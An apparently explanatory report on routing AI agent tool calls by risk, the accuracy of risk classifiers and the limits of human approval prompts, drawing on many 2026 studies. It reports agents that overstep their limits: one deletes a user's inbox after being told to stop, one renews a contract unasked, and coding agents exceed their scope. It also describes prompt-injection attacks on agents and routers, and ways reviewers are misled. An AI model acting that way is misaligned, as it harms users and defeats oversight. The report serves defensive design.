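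**Reading data can expose it.** Designers may miss this risk and label all lookup tools safe because they change nothing. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that a disclosure can't always be undone. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated real tool calls from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (substantial harm). Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying bug fixes to live web applications. Unlike a label that only separates reading from writing, a score for each call can reflect whose record the agent is reading and who will see it.

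The risk of a tool call can depend on what other programs do with its result. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes an assistant that reads a user's email. One of the proposed protections is to let the assistant write drafts and have the user press "send", which makes drafting fairly safe. But if another program sends every draft that has waited for an hour, the same call with the same arguments leads to an email being sent.

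A useful measure of a task's risk is OpenAI's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. When an agent drafts an email, the maximum completed effect is an unsent draft if a person has to press "send", but a sent email if a program sends drafts automatically. Finding it requires tracing what happens after the tool call, which can't be determined from the tool's name or arguments.

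The retailer lets the agent refund up to $50 without approval, and the agent issues a hundred $40 refunds. Every call passes the check, but the retailer loses $4,000. Adding up the individual risks would give a fair estimate if the refunds were unrelated, but one successful prompt injection could cause all hundred. By the tenth refund to the same account, the chance that the next one is fraudulent is far above 2%. A check that doesn't take earlier calls into account will miss this.

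A single permitted payment can also be wrong because of its purpose. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice-processing agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent's work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

Two tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in sequence. The inbox attack that steals customers' addresses works only if the agent uses the profile tool before the email tool, because until then it has read nothing private. Sending an email therefore becomes riskier once the agent has opened a profile.

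The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, warns that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated and turn minor errors into major ones. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination as well as alone. The retailer's six tools form 15 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but 30 tools would form 435 pairs, and longer sequences would add more.

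A whole-task score handles these cases best in principle, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows at the start what the task will involve. A workable compromise is to score each call in light of the task's purpose and the earlier calls. Tool labels still help with a first rough decision about which tools to offer.

### How published guidance classifies agent actions

OWASP, OpenAI and IMDA all offer classifications, but they classify different things.

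OWASP classifies faults in the system. Excessive agency is its name for a weakness that lets a model's bad output cause damage, whatever made the output bad. It has three root causes:

- Excessive functionality, such as a tool for reading documents that can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions, such as a lookup tool whose database credential also allows changes.
- Excessive autonomy, such as deleting a user's files without asking.

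This shows a designer what to remove, but it doesn't rank the actions that remain. OWASP wants a person to approve "high-impact actions" and gives examples, such as publishing a social media post, but no test for what counts as high-impact.

OpenAI classifies these effects as consequential: changes to production systems (the live systems a business runs on), movement of sensitive data, and "material" external or financial actions. It says a company should define an enforced limit, the approval required and a way to recover for each. The company decides how much money counts as material.

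IMDA classifies proposed uses of agents before a company builds or deploys them. Its factors for impact include tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, the range of actions the agent can take and whether those actions can be reversed. Its factors for likelihood include the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. IMDA doesn't weight the factors, so two companies could assess the same refund assistant and reach different results.

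IMDA also describes how Dayos, a company that automates business software, used such questions to sort internal IT requests into tiers. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into the lowest tier, which its agent handles without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the remaining 10% are high-severity requests such as security changes.

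None of Dayos's questions is about probability, so its tiers rank potential harm rather than risk. The company also treats everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, including access requests. That seems too optimistic, because withdrawing access from the wrong person doesn't undo what they have already read.

To assess a $40 refund, a company using OWASP's categories would ask whether the assistant needs the refund tool at all. Using OpenAI's, it would ask whether $40 is material, and using IMDA's, whether refunds are a suitable job for an agent. A company can reasonably ask all three questions. The main disagreement is over how much to let agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude the retailer's refunds and inbox. OpenAI, which sells agents, would allow more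 consequential work with independent checks.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available data come from Anthropic, which sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It found at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, for 80% of the calls, and some human involvement in 73%. Anthropic considers the 73% an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

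The share of tasks that include an irreversible call can be much higher than the share of calls that are irreversible. If every task took 20 calls, the irreversible calls could be concentrated in 0.8% of tasks or spread over as many as 16%. Anthropic can't tell which, because it has no reliable way to link its customers' separate calls into sessions.

The average is also a poor guide to the risk at a support desk. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to undo, and agents that make many small calls count for more in the sample. An agent that answers email can't undo any reply it sends. Anthropic also suspects that many of the apparent data thefts, which were among the riskiest calls, were security tests.

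For its latest list, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' ranking of risks against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency moved from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, said it was the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly. But a ranking of incidents can't give a rate, because it leaves out the calls that did no harm. The retailer could get its own rate by counting irreversible calls in its logs, where it can also see which calls belong to the same task.

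## How tasks are assigned to execution paths

The retailer can now estimate which tasks need checking. A component called a router uses that estimate to assign each incoming request to an execution path. The support desk could have three paths. Order lookups run straight away. For a refund, a second model compares the payment with the customer's message before code sends the money. A bulk change gets the same review before it runs, and another check afterwards confirms that the right records changed.

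### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

A rule-based router is ordinary code that checks facts such as which tool the agent wants to use and how many records it would change. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, coding agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need the user's confirmation to write anywhere else in the home directory. They also need it to submit a workflow, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

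Such rules are deterministic and cost almost nothing to run. Wibowo and Polyzos point out in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2026) that replacing a model call with ordinary code also leaves attackers less to target. But rules check only the features their developers chose. A rule that sends every use of the refund tool for review works well, but one that searches messages for the word "refund" misses a customer who writes "I want my money back."

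In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to choose, for each new agent action, between running it, asking a person and refusing. They trained it on 7,767 labelled actions, many of them from office services such as file sharing, ticketing and a password vault.

The model gives each option a probability. Suppose an action gets 0.60 for running, 0.30 for asking and 0.10 for refusing. If refusing had the highest probability, the software would refuse. Here it doesn't, so the software compares only the other two:

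0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67

The action runs if this number reaches a threshold that the operator sets. The threshold with the best balance of errors was 0.38 for the ticketing service and 0.78 for the password vault. An action whose number falls between these thresholds would therefore run in the ticketing system but wait for a person in the vault.

A general language model can also act as a router if its prompt describes the paths. It needs no training and handles unusual wording, but its answers can vary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a model that labels tools by their consequences. Ten clear tools got the same labels in all ten runs, but for five of ten deliberately difficult tools, the label for the kind of action they perform changed between runs. The system asks the user to review a label when the model's confidence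 is below 0.6. Only 3 of 120 tools fell below that threshold, and some of the tools with unstable labels stayed above it.

Developers can combine these methods. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a router for the company's coding agent. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a model that outputs only "yes" or "no" and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the model blocks an action, it evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few actions that look suspicious.

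Much research on routers concerns a different decision, whether to send a request to a cheap model or an expensive one. Many of these routers learn from the result of each request. *ORACLE* (2026) explains that this works poorly for agents because one task can produce hundreds of requests, and its outcome is known only at the end. Learning to route by risk has a similar problem. The retailer may not discover a wrong return deadline until weeks later, when a customer tries to use it.

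### Too little checking and too much

A router can send a risky task down a path with too few checks, or a harmless task down a path with too many. Chen, Hu and Wang measured both errors. The under-ask rate is the share of actions that needed a question but ran without one, and the over-ask rate is the share that should have run but prompted a question.

| Router | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
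|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7% | 57.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 rarely asks unnecessary questions because it rarely asks any. Safety Sentry does best on both measures together, but it had the advantage of training on examples that followed the test's definitions of when to ask, while the larger models got only a prompt. On an email service absent from its training, its over-ask rate rose to 16.5% and its under-ask rate to 7.7%.

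Classifiers can perform much worse on tasks they weren't trained for. At its strictest setting, the system in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injections in text caused 14 of these errors. It labelled ordinary tool calls, such as writing a file, as attacks, with a confidence of 1.00.

The right balance depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that an action needs a check, C_under the cost of skipping a needed check, and C_over the cost of an unnecessary one. If the check always works, it is worth running when p × C_under is greater than (1 − p) × C_over, which means

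p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If holding up a good refund costs $5 and paying a bad one costs $40, the retailer should check any refund with more than an 11% chance of being bad. For a bulk change that could cost $20,000, the cutoff is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. None of the routers in the table comes close to that accuracy, so it makes more sense to check every bulk change than to predict which ones need checking.

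Even a router with a low over-ask rate can ask mostly unnecessary questions if few actions need one. About a third of the actions in the Safety Sentry test needed a question, but the share may be far smaller in ordinary work. If 20 of 1,000 actions need a question, a router that misses 5% of those and asks about 5% of the rest will ask 19 necessary questions and 49 unnecessary ones. That makes about 72% of its questions unnecessary, which encourages people to approve requests without reading them.

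Anthropic's figures for auto mode show the trade-off in a deployed router. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the quick yes-or-no pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the quick pass missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's words as giving more permission than they did. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change might not mean that it can overwrite the project's history.

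Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, cites research suggesting that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The evidence comes from sessions that Anthropic's own safety system flagged and a model graded. By November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

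*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test of auto mode and several other approval systems, though it also compares them with the researchers' own system. In 102 of the tasks, a user asks a coding agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these tasks is paired with one that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 69.6% with a rule-based checker and 62.7% with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI classifier model instead of Anthropic's, so the actual product might do better or worse.

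These systems did badly because the text of a command does not reveal its effect. The same "clean" command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the router never reads. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container, records what changed, and then has a model decide whether to keep or undo the changes. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. When the same model judged without the record of changes, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the twins.

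Moving a threshold reduces one error and increases the other, but better information can reduce both. The retailer could do a trial run of its bulk update and give the router the number of orders the update would change for each brand. The 3,000 camping orders with the wrong deadline would then be visible before any record changed. A trial run doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as sending an email.

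### Light, Standard and Full paths in AgentRunner

*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes AgentRunner, a complete system for routing by risk. It runs on a commercial platform for chains with several brands and locations, so its problems resemble the retailer's. A model called the Orchestrator reads each request and chooses a path. Another model, the Worker, plans the task and proposes tool calls. Only a component called the ToolGateway can carry out those calls. It checks each one against the user's permissions and the boundaries between brands, and holds riskier calls until a person confirms them.

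| Path | Intended tasks | Checks besides the ToolGateway |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Queries and low-risk single operations | None |
| Standard | Writes and tasks with several steps | A Critic, which is a separate model call, reviews the plan before it runs |
| Full | Batch changes, work across brands or locations, other high-impact tasks | The Critic reviews the plan, a Verifier checks the result, and a Recovery agent proposes repairs |

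The Orchestrator's choice depends on a risk score:

R = 0.35 × operation type + 0.25 × object count + 0.25 × cross-domain scope + 0.15 × past failures

Each of these signals runs from 0 to 1. Operation type is 0 for reading, 0.3 for a single write, 0.7 for a batch write and 1.0 for the most severe operations. Object count is the number of affected records, scaled to fit the range. Cross-domain scope is 1 if the task spans several brands or locations and 0 otherwise. The past failures signal is the share of similar tasks that failed in the previous 30 days. Pan and Hou set the weights using 120 expert-labelled tasks.

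Here are the scores for three of the retailer's tasks, with invented failure rates. On the object scale, one order counts as roughly 0 and 8,000 orders count as 1.

| Signal | Weight | (a) Look up an order | (b) Refund one customer | (c) Change 8,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation type | 0.35 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Object count | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-domain scope | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
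| Past failures | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Risk score | | 0.008 | 0.120 | 0.775 |

Under Pan and Hou's published rule, a task takes the Light path if it scores at most 0.25, writes nothing and stays within one scope. Any other task takes the Standard path if it scores at most 0.60 or writes anything. The rest take the Full path.

The lookup goes to Light. The refund scores low enough for Light, but it is a write, so it goes to Standard. The bulk change scores well above 0.60, but it also goes to Standard because the printed rule sends every write there. This contradicts Pan and Hou's description, which assigns batch changes to Full. The Critic would review the bulk change before it ran, but a Verifier would check the records afterwards only if the system treated the change as a critical write.

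Under the printed rule, almost no tasks would take the Full path. Only reads can reach it, and a read can score at most 0.65. To exceed 0.60, a read would have to span several brands, involve nearly the maximum number of objects and belong to a type of task that fails more than two thirds of the time. Yet Pan and Hou report that 14.9% of tasks took the Full path, so the system they deployed must use a different rule. The printed rule most likely contains a misprint. Removing "or if it writes anything" from the Standard condition would send the bulk change to Full, and writes would still not take the Light path because the Light condition already excludes them.

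Even the corrected rule is lenient. If the retailer changes thousands of shoe orders and no camping orders, with the object count at its maximum and the same failure rate as before, the score is 0.525, which puts the task on the Standard path. The score also leaves out exposure to untrusted text and the amount of money involved, so a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund score the same. If an attacker obtains a hundred refunds through separate requests, each one scores about 0.12. Fixed limits would fix some of these problems, such as sending any change to more than 100 records down the Full path regardless of score.

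### Escalation during a task

*R2V Agent* (2026) notes that an agent's risk changes with its tool calls and earlier actions, so a route chosen at the start can become wrong. Escalation moves a running task to a path with more checks. In AgentRunner, a Light task escalates if the Worker chooses a tool that writes. A task also escalates if the Critic finds a risk not disclosed in the plan, if the task spreads to more records or brands, or if the ToolGateway rates a call as medium or high risk.

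When a customer asks about a parcel that is two days late, the task starts on the Light path. If the Worker chooses the refund tool, the task moves to Standard, where the Critic reviews the payment before it goes out and might flag that the customer never asked for a refund. Moving the task in time requires detecting the write before it happens, and the algorithm that Pan and Hou print doesn't include that step. In their algorithm, only the Critic can trigger escalation, and a Light task never reaches the Critic, so the deployed code must again do more than the printed version.

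Tasks normally move only upwards, from Light to Standard to Full. The Orchestrator can move a task back down if it has explicitly resolved the risk, and an administrator can do so by hand, but the Worker cannot. This is sensible because unnecessary escalation usually adds a few seconds, while a wrong move downwards can let a bad payment through.

But false alarms accumulate when nothing moves a task back down. If each step has a 1% chance of triggering an unnecessary escalation, a task with 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one. Pan and Hou found that around 3% of the tasks on the Standard path were plain queries that had escalated for reasons such as mentioning several brands. The median delay was 4.2 seconds. In a session that lasts all day, the retailer should score each new task again, but only if it also clears the context. Otherwise a hostile email from the morning can still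 influence a task that starts with a low rating in the afternoon.

### How AgentRunner performed on 537 tasks

Pan and Hou collected 537 real tasks over four weeks: 216 queries, 160 single writes, 106 changes to several objects and 55 complex tasks across domains. They compared AgentRunner with a single agent that had no checks, with a version that used the Full path for everything, and with versions that each lacked one component.

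| System | Success | Unreviewed high-risk operations | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no checks | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 s | $0.042 |
| Full path for every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 s | $0.098 |
| AgentRunner | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 s | $0.041 |
| AgentRunner without Critic | 79.3% | 6.3% | 20.8 s | $0.039 |
| AgentRunner without Verifier | 81.7% | 0.9% | 23.5 s | $0.044 |
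| AgentRunner without Recovery | 84.5% | 0.5% | 21.9 s | $0.040 |

AgentRunner and the always-Full version use the same components, so the comparison between them is the most relevant to routing. Routing cut cost by 58% and time by 47%, and the success rate rose by 3.7 percentage points. Pan and Hou attribute the higher success rate to fewer timeouts and unnecessary interruptions on simple tasks.

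The cost saving is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the gain in success rate is less certain. The paper reports a 95% confidence interval for AgentRunner's success rate (86.2% to 91.4%) but not for the difference between the two systems. If the systems had worked on separate samples of tasks, the interval for the difference would be about −0.3 to 7.7 points, which includes zero. Both worked on the same tasks, so a paired comparison might give a clearer answer.

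Of the 537 tasks, 18 (about 3.4%) started on the wrong path. About 44 (8.2%) were escalated. Because that is more than the number misrouted, some escalated tasks must have started on the right path and either become riskier later or been escalated without good reason. The system repaired 67.3% of the 48 tasks that failed at first and went to Recovery (interval 52.4% to 79.8%).

The ablations, which remove one component at a time, suggest that each component helps. Removing the Critic lowers success by 9.6 points, and removing the Verifier lowers it by 7.2. The Verifier's effect is surprisingly large given that it works mainly on the Full path, which handled about 80 tasks. A loss of 7.2 points is 39 tasks, so the Verifier would have to turn about half of that path's tasks from failures into successes. The paper also gives two different costs for the version without the Verifier, $0.044 and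 $0.038.

The safety measure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts high-risk operations that ran without review. Adding a reviewer lowers that count by definition, and a Critic that approved every plan would score as well as a careful one. The retailer needs to know how often customers got the wrong refund with and without review.

Several of the numbers also don't fit together:

- The paper reports unreviewed high-risk operations at 1.2% on the Light path, 0.3% on Standard and 0.0% on Full. Weighted by the share of tasks on each path, these average about 0.75%, not the 0.5% in the headline. The reported interval, 0.1% to 1.2%, covers both.
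- The Full path has a rate of 0.0% inside AgentRunner, but the version that uses it for everything has a rate of 0.6%.
- Queries made up 40.2% of the tasks, yet 54.7% took the Light path. Batch and cross-domain tasks made up 30%, yet only 14.9% took the Full path.
- No whole number of successes out of 537 gives 88.9% or 85.2%. Repeated runs could explain this, but the setup does not mention any.

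The distribution of paths may cover a different set of production tasks, which would explain some of this. But Pan and Hou designed the system, chose the measures and ran the test, which nobody has repeated.

The test also doesn't compare the weighted risk score with a much simpler router that sends reads to Light, single writes to Standard and everything else to Full. If the simpler router did as well, the score would add nothing. The results make a reasonable case that most of this platform's tasks did not need every check, but they provide little evidence that the score identifies the tasks that did.

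### A simulated comparison of routers

*MetaRoute-Bench* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) compares eight routers, which decide what operations a task needs, such as using a tool, running code or verifying a result. Each router handled 180 synthetic tasks 30 times, for 43,200 runs. An adaptive router that could combine several operations succeeded 79.4% of the time. A simple router, a fixed table with one rule for each of three kinds of work, succeeded 76.7% of the time, and answering directly succeeded 52.9% of the time.

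No model or tool ran in this test. Each task is a set of numbers for its difficulty, its ambiguity and how much it needs each operation. With difficulty d from 1 to 4 and ambiguity a, the chance of success starts at

0.69 − 0.075(d − 1) − 0.13a

A task with difficulty 3 and ambiguity 0.4 starts with about a 49% chance of success. Each operation the router chooses raises that chance in proportion to the task's listed need for it, or lowers it slightly if the task doesn't need the operation. A random draw then decides whether the task succeeds.

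The adaptive router reads the same list of needs that the simulator uses to calculate success, so Vidra and colleagues say their result should count as an upper bound. Even with this advantage, the adaptive router beat the fixed table by only 2.7 points, give or take 2.0. It cost 4.7% more, and its cost per successful task was slightly higher. A real router would have to infer a task's needs from a customer's message and could easily do worse than the table.

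The simulation has no attackers and no measure of harm, so it can't show whether routing by risk is safe. But it makes AgentRunner's missing comparison more important. Among the tests described here, only Pan and Hou's compares risk-based paths with full checks on every task.

Vidra and colleagues suggest gathering better evidence in four stages. A company would first replay old tasks and compare the new router's choices with those of the existing system. The router would then make choices on live tasks without affecting them. Next, it would control only low-risk tasks, with a fixed fallback. Finally, the company would run a randomised comparison.

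### Why the worker must not lower its own risk rating

The agent doing the work usually knows the most about it, but a mistake that leads it to take a bad action can also lead it to rate that action as low risk. If a customer falsely claims that a manager has approved her refund and the Worker believes her, it will probably describe the payment as routine.

An agent can also overstep without being deceived. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often coding agents exceed the scope of harmless tasks. Claude Code did so in none of the scenarios that stated what the user had consented to, and in 17.1% of otherwise matching scenarios without that statement. An agent that assumes it has permission for an action has no reason to report it as high-risk.

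Anthropic therefore withholds Claude's own explanations from auto mode's classifier. It also withholds tool results, where an attacker could plant instructions, so the classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching actions that users had not authorised. Without tool results, however, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found an order number in the database or made it up.

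AgentRunner's separation is less complete. The Worker can't approve its own writes on the Standard and Full paths, but the plan it gives the Critic includes its own notes on assumptions and risks, and a persuasive note could influence the review. If the Critic reports a confidence below 0.6, its objection becomes a warning and doesn't block the plan. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets a dangerous plan through whenever the Critic correctly objects with low confidence.

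An agent might also lower its rating by editing the settings that define it. *PegasusAI Studio* requires confirmation for writes outside the project folders partly because such a write could change the agent's permissions. The retailer should similarly keep its routing rules and risk scores where the support agent can't change them.

It is fine for the worker to ask for more checks. A false alarm wastes some time, but the worker may notice a problem that the router missed.

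### The router as a single point of failure

The router decides which other checks a task will get, so one routing mistake can cause the task to skip several of them. If AgentRunner wrongly sent a refund down the Light path and it was not escalated later, it would skip both the Critic and the Verifier. The router may also repeat a mistake across customers, for example by treating every request for "store credit" as a question about an order.

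A router that reads customers' messages is also open to prompt injection. An attacker can write that a request is a routine order query and needs no review. A rule based on the tool call is harder to evade, because the refund tool moves money regardless of the message's wording.

For this reason, Vidra and colleagues recommend that hard controls not depend on a language model's judgment in the router. The software that carries out the calls should enforce access limits and timeouts on every path. AgentRunner's ToolGateway follows this principle, since even Light tasks have to pass through it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, adds that a review works as a gate only if a rejection stops the action, because the agent can carry on if the rejection is only logged.

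The retailer can give the lookup path a credential that only reads orders. If the router sends a refund there by mistake, the payment fails and the task moves to a path with more checks, so the mistake only delays the customer a little. If the router crashes or returns unreadable output, the task should go to the strictest path.

The retailer still needs to measure how often its router checks too little, because those tasks leave few traces. It can run a random sample of Light path tasks through the full set of checks as well. If 300 sampled tasks turn up no mistakes, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the true mistake rate is below 1%, assuming the full checks would have caught any. That is good enough for order lookups. For bulk changes, where the cutoff was one in 4,000, the same confidence would require about 12,000 tasks without a mistake, which is more than the retailer will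 ever have.

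## When an agent must stop for human approval

The retailer can't collect enough data to trust a router with bulk changes, so it could have a person check each one. With approval before action, the harness holds a tool call until a person allows it. If the person refuses or never answers, the call doesn't run.

The harness has to enforce the pause, because a model can ignore an instruction to wait. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

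### Other ways to involve a person

When staff review a log of the agent's actions afterwards, they can fix the cause of a mistake but may not be able to undo the harm.

With monitoring, a person watches the agent and can stop it. This can limit harm that builds up slowly, such as a hundred $40 refunds, but a single email is sent before anyone can react. The stop button also has to both end the task and revoke its credentials. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave its access token valid in another service, while revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

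Experienced users of Claude Code often prefer monitoring the agent to approving each action. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to the news site The Decoder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users do so about twice as often but also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic cautions that monitoring relies on users noticing when the agent goes off track, which gets harder as models write more complicated commands.

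A company can also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of the cloud company KloudStax recommends this for agents that manage infrastructure. The agent can draft a change and test its plan, but the change goes through the same review as an engineer's before it is applied.

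This is safer than a pause alone, because an agent without the power to apply changes can't apply one even if a bug lets its call skip the approval step. The retailer's agent could write the program for a bulk update, for example, and an employee could run it with her own credential. She still has to read the program first, so this design also depends on her attention.

### One refund above the limit

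Suppose the retailer lets its agent refund up to $50 without approval. A customer with a $40 order and a $400 order writes that her tent arrived torn.

1. The model calls the refund tool with the number of the $400 order, the amount and the customer's original card.
2. The harness compares the amount with the limit and holds the call.
3. It saves the conversation and the held call, much as AgentRunner does with its riskier calls, and the agent stops. Nothing has to keep running while the approver is at lunch.
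4. An employee sees the order, the item, the amount, the card and the customer's message. The harness copies these from the held call and the company's records, because a misled model might describe the payment wrongly.
5. She approves. The harness checks that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime and then sends that call once.
6. The harness adds the result to the saved conversation, and the model writes to the customer.

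Her approval covers $400 to that card for that order. If the model then raises the amount to $420 to include shipping, the harness has to get her approval again. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) makes this a design rule, citing earlier work in which the action a user approved differed from the one that ran. An approval should also expire. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones and advises reassessing the task after each approved exception.

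If the employee refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result. The model may then look for another way to finish the job, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes as normal agent behaviour. For example, eight refunds of $50 would achieve the same thing without triggering the limit, so the limit should apply to the total refunded on an order. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions, resumes asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

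### How carefully people read the requests

An approval step protects the retailer only if the employee reads the request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic later said approval fatigue had appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

In its 2026 engineering reports, Anthropic said users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and it takes this as a sign that they read plans more closely. That may be so, but people also reject plans because they want something done differently.

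Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because the right answer was known. While the testers worked on coding tasks, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer who might wipe out a week's work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the classifier in its own product, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

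In this test, having a person review every command the classifier allowed, to catch what it missed, would have added very little. The testers refused 6 of those 116 commands.

Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

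Many people turn approval prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and attributed 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). Because the analysis covers only reports of harm, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

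Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what people want. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. A system that learned its permissions from those approvals could therefore permit actions the practitioners don't want.

### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in its working folder and contact approved servers without asking, and prompts the user only when the agent tries to go beyond those limits. Anthropic measured an 84% drop in prompts in its internal use.

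OpenAI went further by adding an automatic reviewer for actions that would leave the sandbox. Its coding agent, Codex, then stopped for human approval about 200 times less often, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have needed a person's approval without the reviewer. The reviewer allowed 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and asked the user in 3.

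Both companies counted interruptions, but those counts don't measure safety. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in a synthetic test, so about one in ten got through. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer.

People don't necessarily read approval requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or deny every action and approved 40% of those seven. A second group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. This group approved 67% of the prompts it received for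 the seven actions.

The rules helped little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, which put off most decisions until later. The comparison is imperfect because the researcher assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, and people in that group saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. The decisions also took about two minutes in total, which is probably too short for much fatigue to develop. That makes the 40% worrying, because even people who weren't worn out by prompts allowed a lot that nobody had requested.

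### Making each request understandable

People can also approve harmful actions because the request, like the "clean" command, doesn't show what the action will do. Hossain and colleagues studied harm that results from a combination of steps. In their example, a user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request seems fine on its own because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

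They gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
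| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved clearly fewer unsafe requests when they were shown more information. It is less certain that adding a statement of the consequence to the full log helps, because the 95% interval for that difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they would probably do worse in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

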